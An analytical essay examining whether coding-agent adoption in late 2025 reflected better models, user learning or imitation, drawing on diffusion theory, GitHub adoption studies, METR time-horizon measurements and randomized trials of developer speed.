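A company that adopts agents has to change its programmers' habits, but it also has to write tests that agents can run, decide who reviews their output, and write down what employees previously knew but hadn't documented. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the effect of such investments on productivity statistics the productivity J-curve. While employees build new routines, their hours count as input but the routines don't count as output, so measured productivity falls or lags. Later, the routines help produce output that does count. Because nobody recorded the routines as an investment, measured productivity then rises by more than actual productivity.

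Suppose ten programmers finish 100 tasks a month. For six months, two of them work only on preparing the code base for agents, and the team finishes 80 tasks a month. Then all ten return to normal work and finish 130 a month. Output rises 63% between the sixth and seventh months but is only 30% higher than at the start, and the team has used the same model throughout. The team finished 120 fewer tasks during the preparation, which takes four months at the new rate to make up.

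Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson were explaining the statistics of whole economies, where such lags can last for years. At a single company, disappointing results are as consistent with the early part of a J-curve as with a tool that doesn't help, so a manager can always say that the gains are still to come. To check this, an outsider has to see whether the company is investing in new routines.

Many projects on GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, contain guidance files, in which developers tell agents how the project works and what conventions to follow. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that 22% of the projects with such files had never changed them after adding them, while 14% had changed them more than 20 times. About one in eight had over 1,000 lines of guidance. But the amount of guidance hardly correlated with the share of a project's commits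 (saved changes) that visibly involved an agent. The study didn't measure productivity, so we can't tell whether the projects that put the most work into guidance also gained the most.

### How use spreads

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published an equation for the spread of new products:

dp/dt = (γ + λp)(1 − p)

Here p is the share of people who have adopted the product, dp/dt is how fast that share grows, and 1 − p is the share who haven't adopted it yet. People in this last group adopt at a rate γ because of outside influences such as news and advertising, and at a further rate λp because of people who already use the product. Suppose γ is 1% a month and λ is 40%. At the start, 1% of the population adopts per month. Once a fifth have adopted, the pace is 7.2% a month, and at the halfway point it is 10.5%, about ten times the starting pace, without any improvement in the product.

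The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that tiny differences between people can determine whether a behavior spreads. In his model, each person has a social threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. This differs from a capability threshold, which concerns how reliable a tool is. His example was a crowd that might riot, but the model also applies to an office of 100 programmers. One tries agents unprompted, one does so after seeing one colleague use them, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first programmer prompts the second, they prompt the third, and eventually all 100 use agents. But if the programmer who needed one example needs two instead, adoption stops after the first person.

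A visitor would find that everyone in one office had converted and almost no one in the other had, though the staff are nearly identical. If a slightly better model wins over that one hesitant programmer, 98 more conversions follow that have little to do with the model's quality. Both the model and imitation would then have caused the wave.

People also care whether a tool works for those who have tried it. The economist Peyton Young therefore added a third mechanism, social learning, in which people adopt once they have seen enough good results. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) compares social learning with contagion, as in the Bass equation, and with social influence, as in Granovetter's model.

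In Young's main example of social learning, each person's initial belief counts as much as a certain number of observations. Suppose a programmer believes that agents save one hour a week, and would use them if they saved two. They actually save four. If the programmer's belief counts as much as ten observations, hearing of five typical results would change the programmer's mind, since (10 × 1 + 5 × 4)/15 = 2. Someone with long experience of bad agents, whose belief counts as much as 50 observations, would need to hear of 25. If a new model raised the actual saving to seven hours, the first programmer would need to hear of only two results from it, and the second only ten.

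This quantifies Cherny's remark about "legacy memories". Experienced users are slower to change their minds because new evidence has to outweigh more past experience. A better model makes them change their minds faster, but so does seeing dozens of acquaintances post about their successes in a single week.

Young found that each mechanism leaves its own mark on the adoption curve, even if people differ greatly from one another:

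- Contagion: the pace of adoption divided by p(1 − p) always falls. Adoption therefore can't speed up any more once half the population has adopted.
- Social influence: adoption either slows from the start or grows faster than exponentially, provided that very low thresholds are rarer than slightly higher ones. It can keep speeding up well past the halfway point.
- Social learning: adoption always slows at first, because the earliest users have produced few results for others to see. It can speed up later, also past the halfway point.

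These patterns were derived for a large population whose members meet at random, a product that stays the same, and users who never give it up. But coding agents changed every few weeks, and many people gave up on them and came back. Kandler and Steele showed that a typical adoption curve can fit either social learning or a population whose members have different thresholds for adopting, and they expect both to play a part. Young uses the curve's shape to judge which mechanism is more plausible when there is no information about individuals, not as proof of a cause.

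### What the GitHub data can and can't show

Robbes and colleagues estimate that between 22.2% and 28.7% of established GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. They examined 128,018 projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. About 12% referred to agents' files, and another 10% did not but had commits or pull requests with signs of an agent's involvement. The higher estimate allows for hidden use. Only 61% of the projects with files also had commits that showed signs of an agent, so the researchers assumed that their search for commits had also missed about 39% of the adopters without files.

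They also dated the first sign of an agent in each project. Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic first released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several other agents came out. It slowed somewhat between September and December, then sped up sharply at the start of 2026.

The last change is evidence against contagion at constant rates. The share of adopters can't have changed much within a few weeks, so p(1 − p) was nearly constant while adoption sped up. Young's ratio must have risen, which this kind of contagion doesn't allow. Robbes and colleagues point to the models released in late 2025, such as Opus 4.5. But adoption sped up about five weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, so the holidays and the enthusiastic posts around New Year fit the timing at least as well. A good model whose reputation took a few weeks to spread would also fit.

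The curves for separate products don't show whether a better model or a general fashion for agents sped up growth. Claude Code's curve has all the bends, and Codex's rose more steeply in 2026. Cursor, an AI code editor, also sped up at the start of 2026, but GitHub's Copilot grew more steadily. A fashion for agents should have sped up Copilot's growth too, but so should a better model, because Copilot lets its users choose Anthropic's models.

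These data are too coarse to tell Young's three mechanisms apart, let alone from better models. They record when a project first used an agent, not how much it relied on one. Karpathy was already using Claude and Codex every day in October, so his reversal wouldn't appear in the curve. The data also count projects instead of people. The home automation project ioBroker began using agents in all 48 of its sampled repositories almost overnight, which counts as 48 adoptions but may have been a single decision.

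The sample also excludes the projects where a holiday effect should be strongest. Robbes and colleagues drew up their list in August 2025, so it contains no projects started over Christmas. Agent use is much more common in young projects. In the youngest tenth of the sample, 26% contained references to agents' files, compared with 8% in the oldest tenth.

Finally, different coding agents leave different traces on GitHub. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the same team searched all of GitHub on 20 October 2025 and found about 2.7 million commits with Claude's usual email address but only 305 with Codex's. Codex shows up mainly in branch names and pull request labels, and users of both products can turn some of these signs off. If many people switch products or change a setting, the curve can bend even if no more people are using agents.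 To separate imitation from social learning, researchers would need to know when each person started, whom they knew, and what results they had seen.

### Date, tenure and type of user

AI companies have better data, since their logs can follow the same account for months. But even perfect logs have a limitation, because a user's tenure, the time since they started using a tool, is tied to two dates:

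calendar date = adoption date + tenure

Suppose a company records how often agents succeed for three groups of users:

| Started using agents in | Success in September | Success in November | Success in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| November | | 34% | 44% |
| January | | | 38% |

Within each group, success rises by ten points every two months. Newcomers also do better as time goes on, but only by four points every two months. These numbers fit at least three explanations exactly:

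| Explanation | Gain from better models, per two months | Gain from practice, per two months | Each group compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models did all the work, and later adopters are less able | 10 points | 0 | 6 points worse |
| Models and practice both helped, and all groups are alike | 4 points | 6 points | The same |
| Practice did all the work, and later adopters are more able | 0 | 10 points | 4 points better |

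Many other combinations are possible, because adding k points to the effect of the date and subtracting k points from each of the effects of tenure and adoption date gives the same success rates. Data on more users or a longer period wouldn't rule any of them out. Demographers have the same trouble separating the effects of age, historical period and year of birth.

The problem only affects steady trends. If the September and November groups had both suddenly gained 15 points in the last week of November, gradual practice couldn't explain it. Usage data can therefore show a jump on a particular date, but without further assumptions they can't show how much of a steady rise comes from better models and how much from better users, because both steady model progress across a threshold and gradual user learning predict a steady rise.

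Sharp release dates help separate model improvements from user learning, because a user gains only a few days of practice between the week before a release and the week after. Researchers can compare the same people's results in those two weeks and attribute most of a sudden change to the new model. This was harder in November 2025, when four major releases came within 13 days. Early results can also be skewed because the first people to try a new model are usually the most enthusiastic.

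Forced model changes avoid that bias. When a company retires a model, everyone who used it has to switch, whether or not they expect the new one to be better. A new default comes close to this because many people never change the setting. OpenAI made such a change when it switched Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The comparison still fails if the company updates the harness on the same day.

Comparing newcomers with experienced users on the same day holds the available models constant. In the example, users who started in September do 12 points better in January than those who started in January. But practice may not explain the whole gap, because people who start early may be better at using agents to begin with. A company could rule this out by giving teams access in random order, so that early and late starters are alike on average.

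Even then, experienced users are the ones who didn't quit. Suppose one user succeeds 20% of the time and another 60%. If the first gives up, the average rises from 40% to 60% without anyone improving. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* addresses this problem in data from Chinese classrooms. Pupils got a given musical pitch right 65.6% of the time on their first practice and 72.7% on their thirtieth, but only about 12% of cases reached 30 attempts, so the paper recalculates the curve using only those cases. Researchers who study AI users can do the same by following a fixed group from the start, though people who persist may not be typical of everyone else.

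### What each explanation predicts

Given this information, the main explanations predict different patterns. In the table below, newcomers are in their first weeks with coding agents, and veterans have used them for at least several months. A better harness should produce much the same pattern as a model jump, but only among users of one product. Free time to retest should bring people back to the agents during the holidays, whatever results they get.

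| Explanation | Newcomers | Veterans | Timing | Users of rival products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model jump | Do clearly better than people who started just before the release | Improve without changing how they work | Within days of switching to the new model | Gain nothing until their own product gets a comparable model |
| Crossed threshold | Do slightly better than the previous month's newcomers, but far more of them keep delegating | Delegate much more of some kinds of work, while success rates follow the old trend | Different months for different tasks and users | Start delegating when their own model becomes reliable enough |
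| Learning | Do no better than earlier newcomers did with the same model | Improve with tenure, sometimes in a leap after a dip | Depends on when each person started or changed methods, not on releases | Improve with their own tenure and keep part of the skill if they switch products |
| Imitation | Arrive in larger numbers but get no better results | Use and praise agents more but get no better results | Follows popular posts and colleagues' adoption | Become keener too, or switch to whichever product their colleagues praise |

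## What task-horizon measurements show about late 2025 and early 2026

METR gives every model the same tasks, and no ordinary user takes part. Its measurements should therefore have jumped if the models suddenly improved, but stayed on their old trend if programmers changed their minds because they had learned to write better instructions, had time off or had enthusiastic colleagues.

### How METR measures a time horizon

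METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. A typical task is to write a working function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The professionals are new to the project, and METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

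METR then puts the model in a harness and adjusts the setup on a small, separate set of tasks. Next, it runs the agent on each real task about six to eight times, checks for cheating, and counts each run as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, the task length at which that chance is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but 1.2 hours if β is 0.6.

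To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws new random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and measures how much the horizon changes. METR uses a model's release date only to plot the horizon on a chart, not to fit the horizon, so the method doesn't force the horizons onto a smooth trend.

Users' skill doesn't affect these measurements, but METR's does, because METR chooses the harness, the software used to test the models. When it switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of these differences were due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. The harness could therefore explain why one model's horizon is a third longer than another's.

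### November: close to the trend

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened 80% horizons generally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The horizons for the last three models in the table are corrected values from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figures for o3 and GPT-5, and the interval for Opus 4.5, predate the correction, which affected earlier models less. Each prediction starts from the model in the row above and uses METR's doubling time of 131 days.

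| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | Predicted from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 | 3.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.8–12.2 | 6.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | – | 5.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–66 | 7.9 hours |

Opus 4.5, the model that many converts credit, was below the predicted 6.3 hours even before the correction, when its horizon was 5.3 hours. But this result depends on the starting point. The prediction is 4.2 hours counting from Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) and 4.5 hours counting from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). Opus 4.5 falls in the middle of these predictions, about where a model on the trend should be.

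METR fitted the 131-day figure after Opus 4.5 came out, so this test is slightly circular. But *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already estimated in August 2025 that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

People who followed METR's chart that winter had some reason to see a jump, but it was largely due to which tasks were in the suite. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December, using the older suite of 170 tasks. On that suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138, so the horizon had doubled in three and a half months. On the new suite, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 11% higher and the one for GPT-5 was 55% higher, which reduced the gap to a factor of 1.5. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of 102 days on the old tasks and 188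 days on the new ones.

That first estimate came out about a week before Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind. Programmers who praised agents over the holidays may therefore have already seen the chart, so their testimony isn't fully independent of it.

The trend for the best available model can also differ from what users of one company's products experienced. A Claude Code user who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 got a horizon 2.4 times as long on the old tasks with METR's old software, or 1.6 times as long with the new software. The two models were released eight weeks apart, and the trend predicts a factor of only 1.3 over that time. For OpenAI's users, horizons grew by a factor of about 1.6 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, when the trend predicted nearly 2. So Anthropic's customers may have had a jump while the best available models stayed on trend. That would explain why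 so many conversion stories feature Opus 4.5, but not why Karpathy thought Codex had crossed a threshold in the same month, or why Willison noticed no difference when he went back to Sonnet 4.5.

### February: possibly above it

Opus 4.6 is the best candidate for an above-trend model. It came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so at a doubling time of 131 days, its horizon should have been 1.47 times as long. That predicts 7.8 hours from Opus 4.5's uncorrected 5 hours 20 minutes, or 7.2 hours from the corrected 4.9 hours. The second prediction is the fairer comparison because the 12.0 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 is also a corrected figure. The trend would not have reached 12.0 hours for about another three months.

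The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes 7.2. David Rein of METR warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones in the suite. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably, according to Planned Obsolescence.

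But a wide interval doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was on trend. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were tested on the same ones. If the suite inflates both models' horizons, the ratio between them can still be fairly accurate. Testing the ratio properly would require resampling the tasks for both models together, but METR computes each model's interval separately.

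Results on individual tasks show more clearly what improved. About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR looked at the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always solve. Opus 4.6 still failed one of them every time. On the other five, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%, 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86%, and 50% to 100%. Four of these five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems in which the agent tries to optimize something, such as the speed of a program.

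Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the trend predicts. Other models' horizons generally change by only 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. So there is no good reason to exclude those scores, but the evidence for a jump comes from very few tasks of one kind.

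Users may still have noticed that kind of improvement. Opus 4.6 could have been a real jump for someone working on a project like Karpathy's autoresearch, while someone repairing an old billing system might have noticed little.

Most other reasonable ways of analyzing the data bring Opus 4.6 closer to the trend. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Capping every task's estimated length at eight hours reduces recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

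### Did the trend itself get steeper?

A series of models can be on trend while the trend is speeding up. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. For the period since 2024, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89. These changes sound small but compound quickly:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Both suites, 2019 to 2025 | 3.6-fold |
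| 165 days | Old suite, since 2023 | 4.6-fold |
| 131 days | New suite, since 2023 | 6.9-fold |
| 109 days | Old suite, since 2024 | 10-fold |
| 89 days | New suite, since 2024 | 17-fold |

METR got the shorter doubling times by remeasuring old models on its new task suite. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR suspects that the added tasks differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The intervals for the new doubling time of 131 days (107 to 161) and the old one of 165 days (129 to 211) overlap.

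Some commentators concluded that task horizons were growing tenfold a year. Metavert, for instance, puts growth at about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before. One plausible cause is that AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. But even if growth did speed up, it did so in 2024. That would have made agents worth using sooner, perhaps by many months, without producing an unusual change in December 2025.

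Other readers thought people were drawing too much from Opus 4.5 alone, and one of them checked it against other tests. If Opus models had improved since Opus 4 as fast as the cheaper Sonnet models, Opus 4.5 was about 4.5 months ahead of schedule on METR's original estimate of its 50% horizon. It was only 1.3 months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and about on schedule on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source projects, so METR's estimate was the outlier. The two product lines may not improve at the same rate, as this check assumes, but the new suite later pointed in the same direction.

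Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than they affect any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would stay the same if an error scaled every horizon equally, but not if the error grew with task length. Giving the harder tasks to stronger people could cause that kind of error, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had done so.

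*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that difficulty rises unevenly as METR's tasks get longer. This is mostly because tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. The unevenness doesn't distort the recent trend much, since the 50% horizons of late 2025 were well above 30 minutes. In that higher range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it is reasonable to compare these horizons by their ratios.

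### The 80% horizon barely moved in November

Karpathy said in April that he could no longer remember when he had last corrected an agent. His claim is about reliability, so the 80% horizon is a better test of it than the 50% horizon.

When METR released the figures, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4.5's was about 27 minutes on the same suite. The old suite's doubling time of 165 days would have put it at about 40 minutes. So Opus 4.5 was about a third above the trend at 50% reliability (289 minutes instead of 218) and about a third below it at 80%.

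A real jump should have moved the model ahead at both the 50% and 80% levels. A curve that is too shallow produces this combination instead, because it lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon. METR's fitting mistake had this effect, and so do a few failures on very easy tasks. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these hypothetical results are better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

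METR also found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen task families better than a separate slope for each model. With a single slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every model. Much of the apparent increase in this ratio, from 5.5 for GPT-5 to nearly 11 for Opus 4.5, may therefore be noise.

The flat stretch in difficulty is another possible reason for the slow progress at 80%. A small gain in ability could carry models through the 2-to-30-minute range, but getting beyond half an hour would take a larger one. The 80% horizon would then appear to stall at around 25 to 30 minutes even if ability rose steadily.

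METR's experiment implies that by February the 80% horizon had risen to a little over an hour, the actual figure for Opus 4.6. That is close to what steady doubling would produce, since GPT-5's 25 minutes, doubling every 131 days, would have reached 65 minutes by the release of Opus 4.6. The comparison mixes the two suites, but it gives no sign of a jump in reliability over the winter as a whole.

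Even so, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. Ord's first model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was closer to a tenth. Some of this comes from noise in the task lengths, and some from real differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

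Someone who gives GPT-5 every two-hour job will see it fail about half the time, as METR's 50% horizon predicts. But someone using the same model who has learned to recognize the third of those jobs it always gets right, and delegates only those, will almost never see it fail. A user can therefore honestly report near-perfect results at task lengths where METR's curve gives a 50% success rate. Users could also have become far more satisfied over the winter by learning which jobs to delegate, as Hashimoto did, and METR's data would not show it.

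### An index that did speed up

The best evidence that progress accelerated comes from AECI, Anthropic's index of its own models' capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at the company. It found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though METR considered the cause uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also estimated that AI capabilities more broadly were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

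The date fits the winter well, but a faster rate takes time to make a difference. If progress had run at 1.9 times the old pace since October 1, three months would have produced as much progress as 5.7 months did before. By New Year, Anthropic's models would have been less than three months ahead of the old schedule, which is hardly enough to explain how people went from dismissing agents to depending on them. The faster pace would help explain Opus 4.6, which had a measured horizon of 12.0 hours. By the time of its release, the horizon would have grown from 4.9 hours to 10.2 at the faster pace, compared with 7.2 on the ordinary trend.

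dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, read the same data differently. After redrawing METR's graph in several ways, dprkay thought it likely that progress had jumped with the larger Mythos models and then continued at a moderately faster pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Mythos arrived in spring 2026, so on this reading much of the acceleration came after the programmers had changed their minds, which would better fit the later shift in security work.

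AECI does not depend on METR's tasks, but it does depend on Anthropic, which also had the right to redact the report. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The index also includes models that Anthropic had not released, so it can rise before users have a new model to try.

Taken literally, the growth in the horizon between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 57 days. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about ten work weeks by November 2026. METR published results from a new suite that month. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models managed tasks of about one work week and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Horizons on different suites aren't strictly comparable,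 but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to the choice of tasks. If there was a jump in February, later models did not repeat it.

The 3.6-month doubling time also supports the argument for tenfold growth. At that pace, the time horizon would grow from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours to 39 hours in about 11 months, by late October 2026. A forecaster who extended the faster trend and ignored users' conversion stories would have been about right.

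### What the tasks leave out

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated by February, with the best models able to do almost everything in it. People had completed only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. So the chart covers the winter reasonably well, but it can't show whether there was a jump in the spring.

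*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the replacement suite in November 2026. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

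Automatic scoring makes agents look more useful than they are, even in ordinary programming. In a study summarized in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Maintainers may object to working code because it is hard to read or breaks the project's conventions. Needlessly long code, which Karpathy complained about, is a problem of this kind, and METR's pass marks don't measure it.

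This wouldn't affect the test for a jump if real work always lagged behind the benchmarks by the same factor, because both trends would have the same slope. But the factor may be growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on OpenAI's and Google's internal AI use with METR-style horizons extrapolated from general capability scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. The exact ratios mean little because Naam is comparing a projection with company data on different tasks, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

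Researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience with their own work. None of the six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

In October 2025, Karpathy was also judging agents as potential employees, and the models of late 2026 still fell short of that standard at Epoch. The enthusiastic reports from the winter mostly concern smaller, well-specified jobs with results the user could check, and these are much closer to METR's tasks. For those jobs, the measurements suggest fast but fairly steady progress through November and December. They also suggest a possible jump in February on work where an agent can optimize a numerical score, but by then Karpathy had already been handing over most of his coding for two months.

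## Randomized trials of developer speed

METR's task horizons measure what models can do without an ordinary user. METR also ran two randomized trials to find out whether AI saves skilled programmers time in their own work. In the first trial, in early 2025, AI slowed developers down. The second began that August and suggests a modest speedup, but so many developers avoided working without AI that METR considers the result unreliable.

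### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

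Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

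Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though this may be due to chance. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, later estimated from the same trial that AI made the finished changes 1.2 to 2.6 times as long. A trial that measured productivity by lines of code could therefore have reported a gain, even though this one found that AI reduced productivity.

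The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but the coin flips had given that group slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including F adjusts for task difficulty, so β measures the effect of AI. With this adjustment, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

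The interval is wide because individual tasks are unpredictable. Domenic Denicola, who maintains a browser engine called jsdom and took part in the trial, expected one AI-allowed task to take 30 minutes, but it took over four hours. A bug he expected to fix in 20 minutes without AI took six. The slowdown doesn't seem to come from timekeeping errors. On the tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports.

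Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Karpathy had also found that agents missed what was unusual about nanochat.

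### What the developers believed

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had done so by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to observe because a developer who finishes a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken by hand.

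The developers may also have overestimated their speed because they enjoyed the work more. Denicola found that getting an agent to write repetitive tests was a kind of game, more fun than writing them himself but, he thought, no faster. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that they found it valuable, possibly because it made the work less tiring.

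A skilled user can sincerely report working faster when the tool slowed them down, and experience with the tool may not correct the error. But this applies mainly to modest effects, so the trial gives more reason to doubt a reported gain of 20% than a much larger one. If Karpathy misjudged the time saved on his 30-minute dashboard by a factor of three, he still saved a lot.

### Did inexperience cause the slowdown?

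Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Willison (2025) suggested that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning to use them. If so, the same models could have saved them time after more practice, and the developers could later have changed their minds about the tools even if the models had not improved.

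Becker and colleagues looked for such learning by comparing developers who had used Cursor before with those who hadn't. AI slowed both groups by similar amounts. The researchers also left out each developer's earliest AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight, and the slowdown hardly changed. These results are evidence against the idea that developers only needed to learn the basics. But the average developer completed just 8.5 AI-allowed tasks of about two hours each, so the second check covers roughly 17 hours of practice, and few tasks remain after leaving out eight.

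The third check grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor, including use before the trial. Developers showed no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI, but all of those tasks came from one developer. After the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial began. AI had slowed this developer down, and including both developers moves the estimate from a 25% speedup to about zero.

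Two developers are too few to show whether long practice with AI makes people faster. Even with more developers, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who find a tool helpful tend to keep using it. Heavy users may also get worse at working without AI. If a task that once took a developer 100 minutes without AI now takes 125, finishing it in 100 minutes with AI looks like a 20% saving, though the developer is no faster than before.

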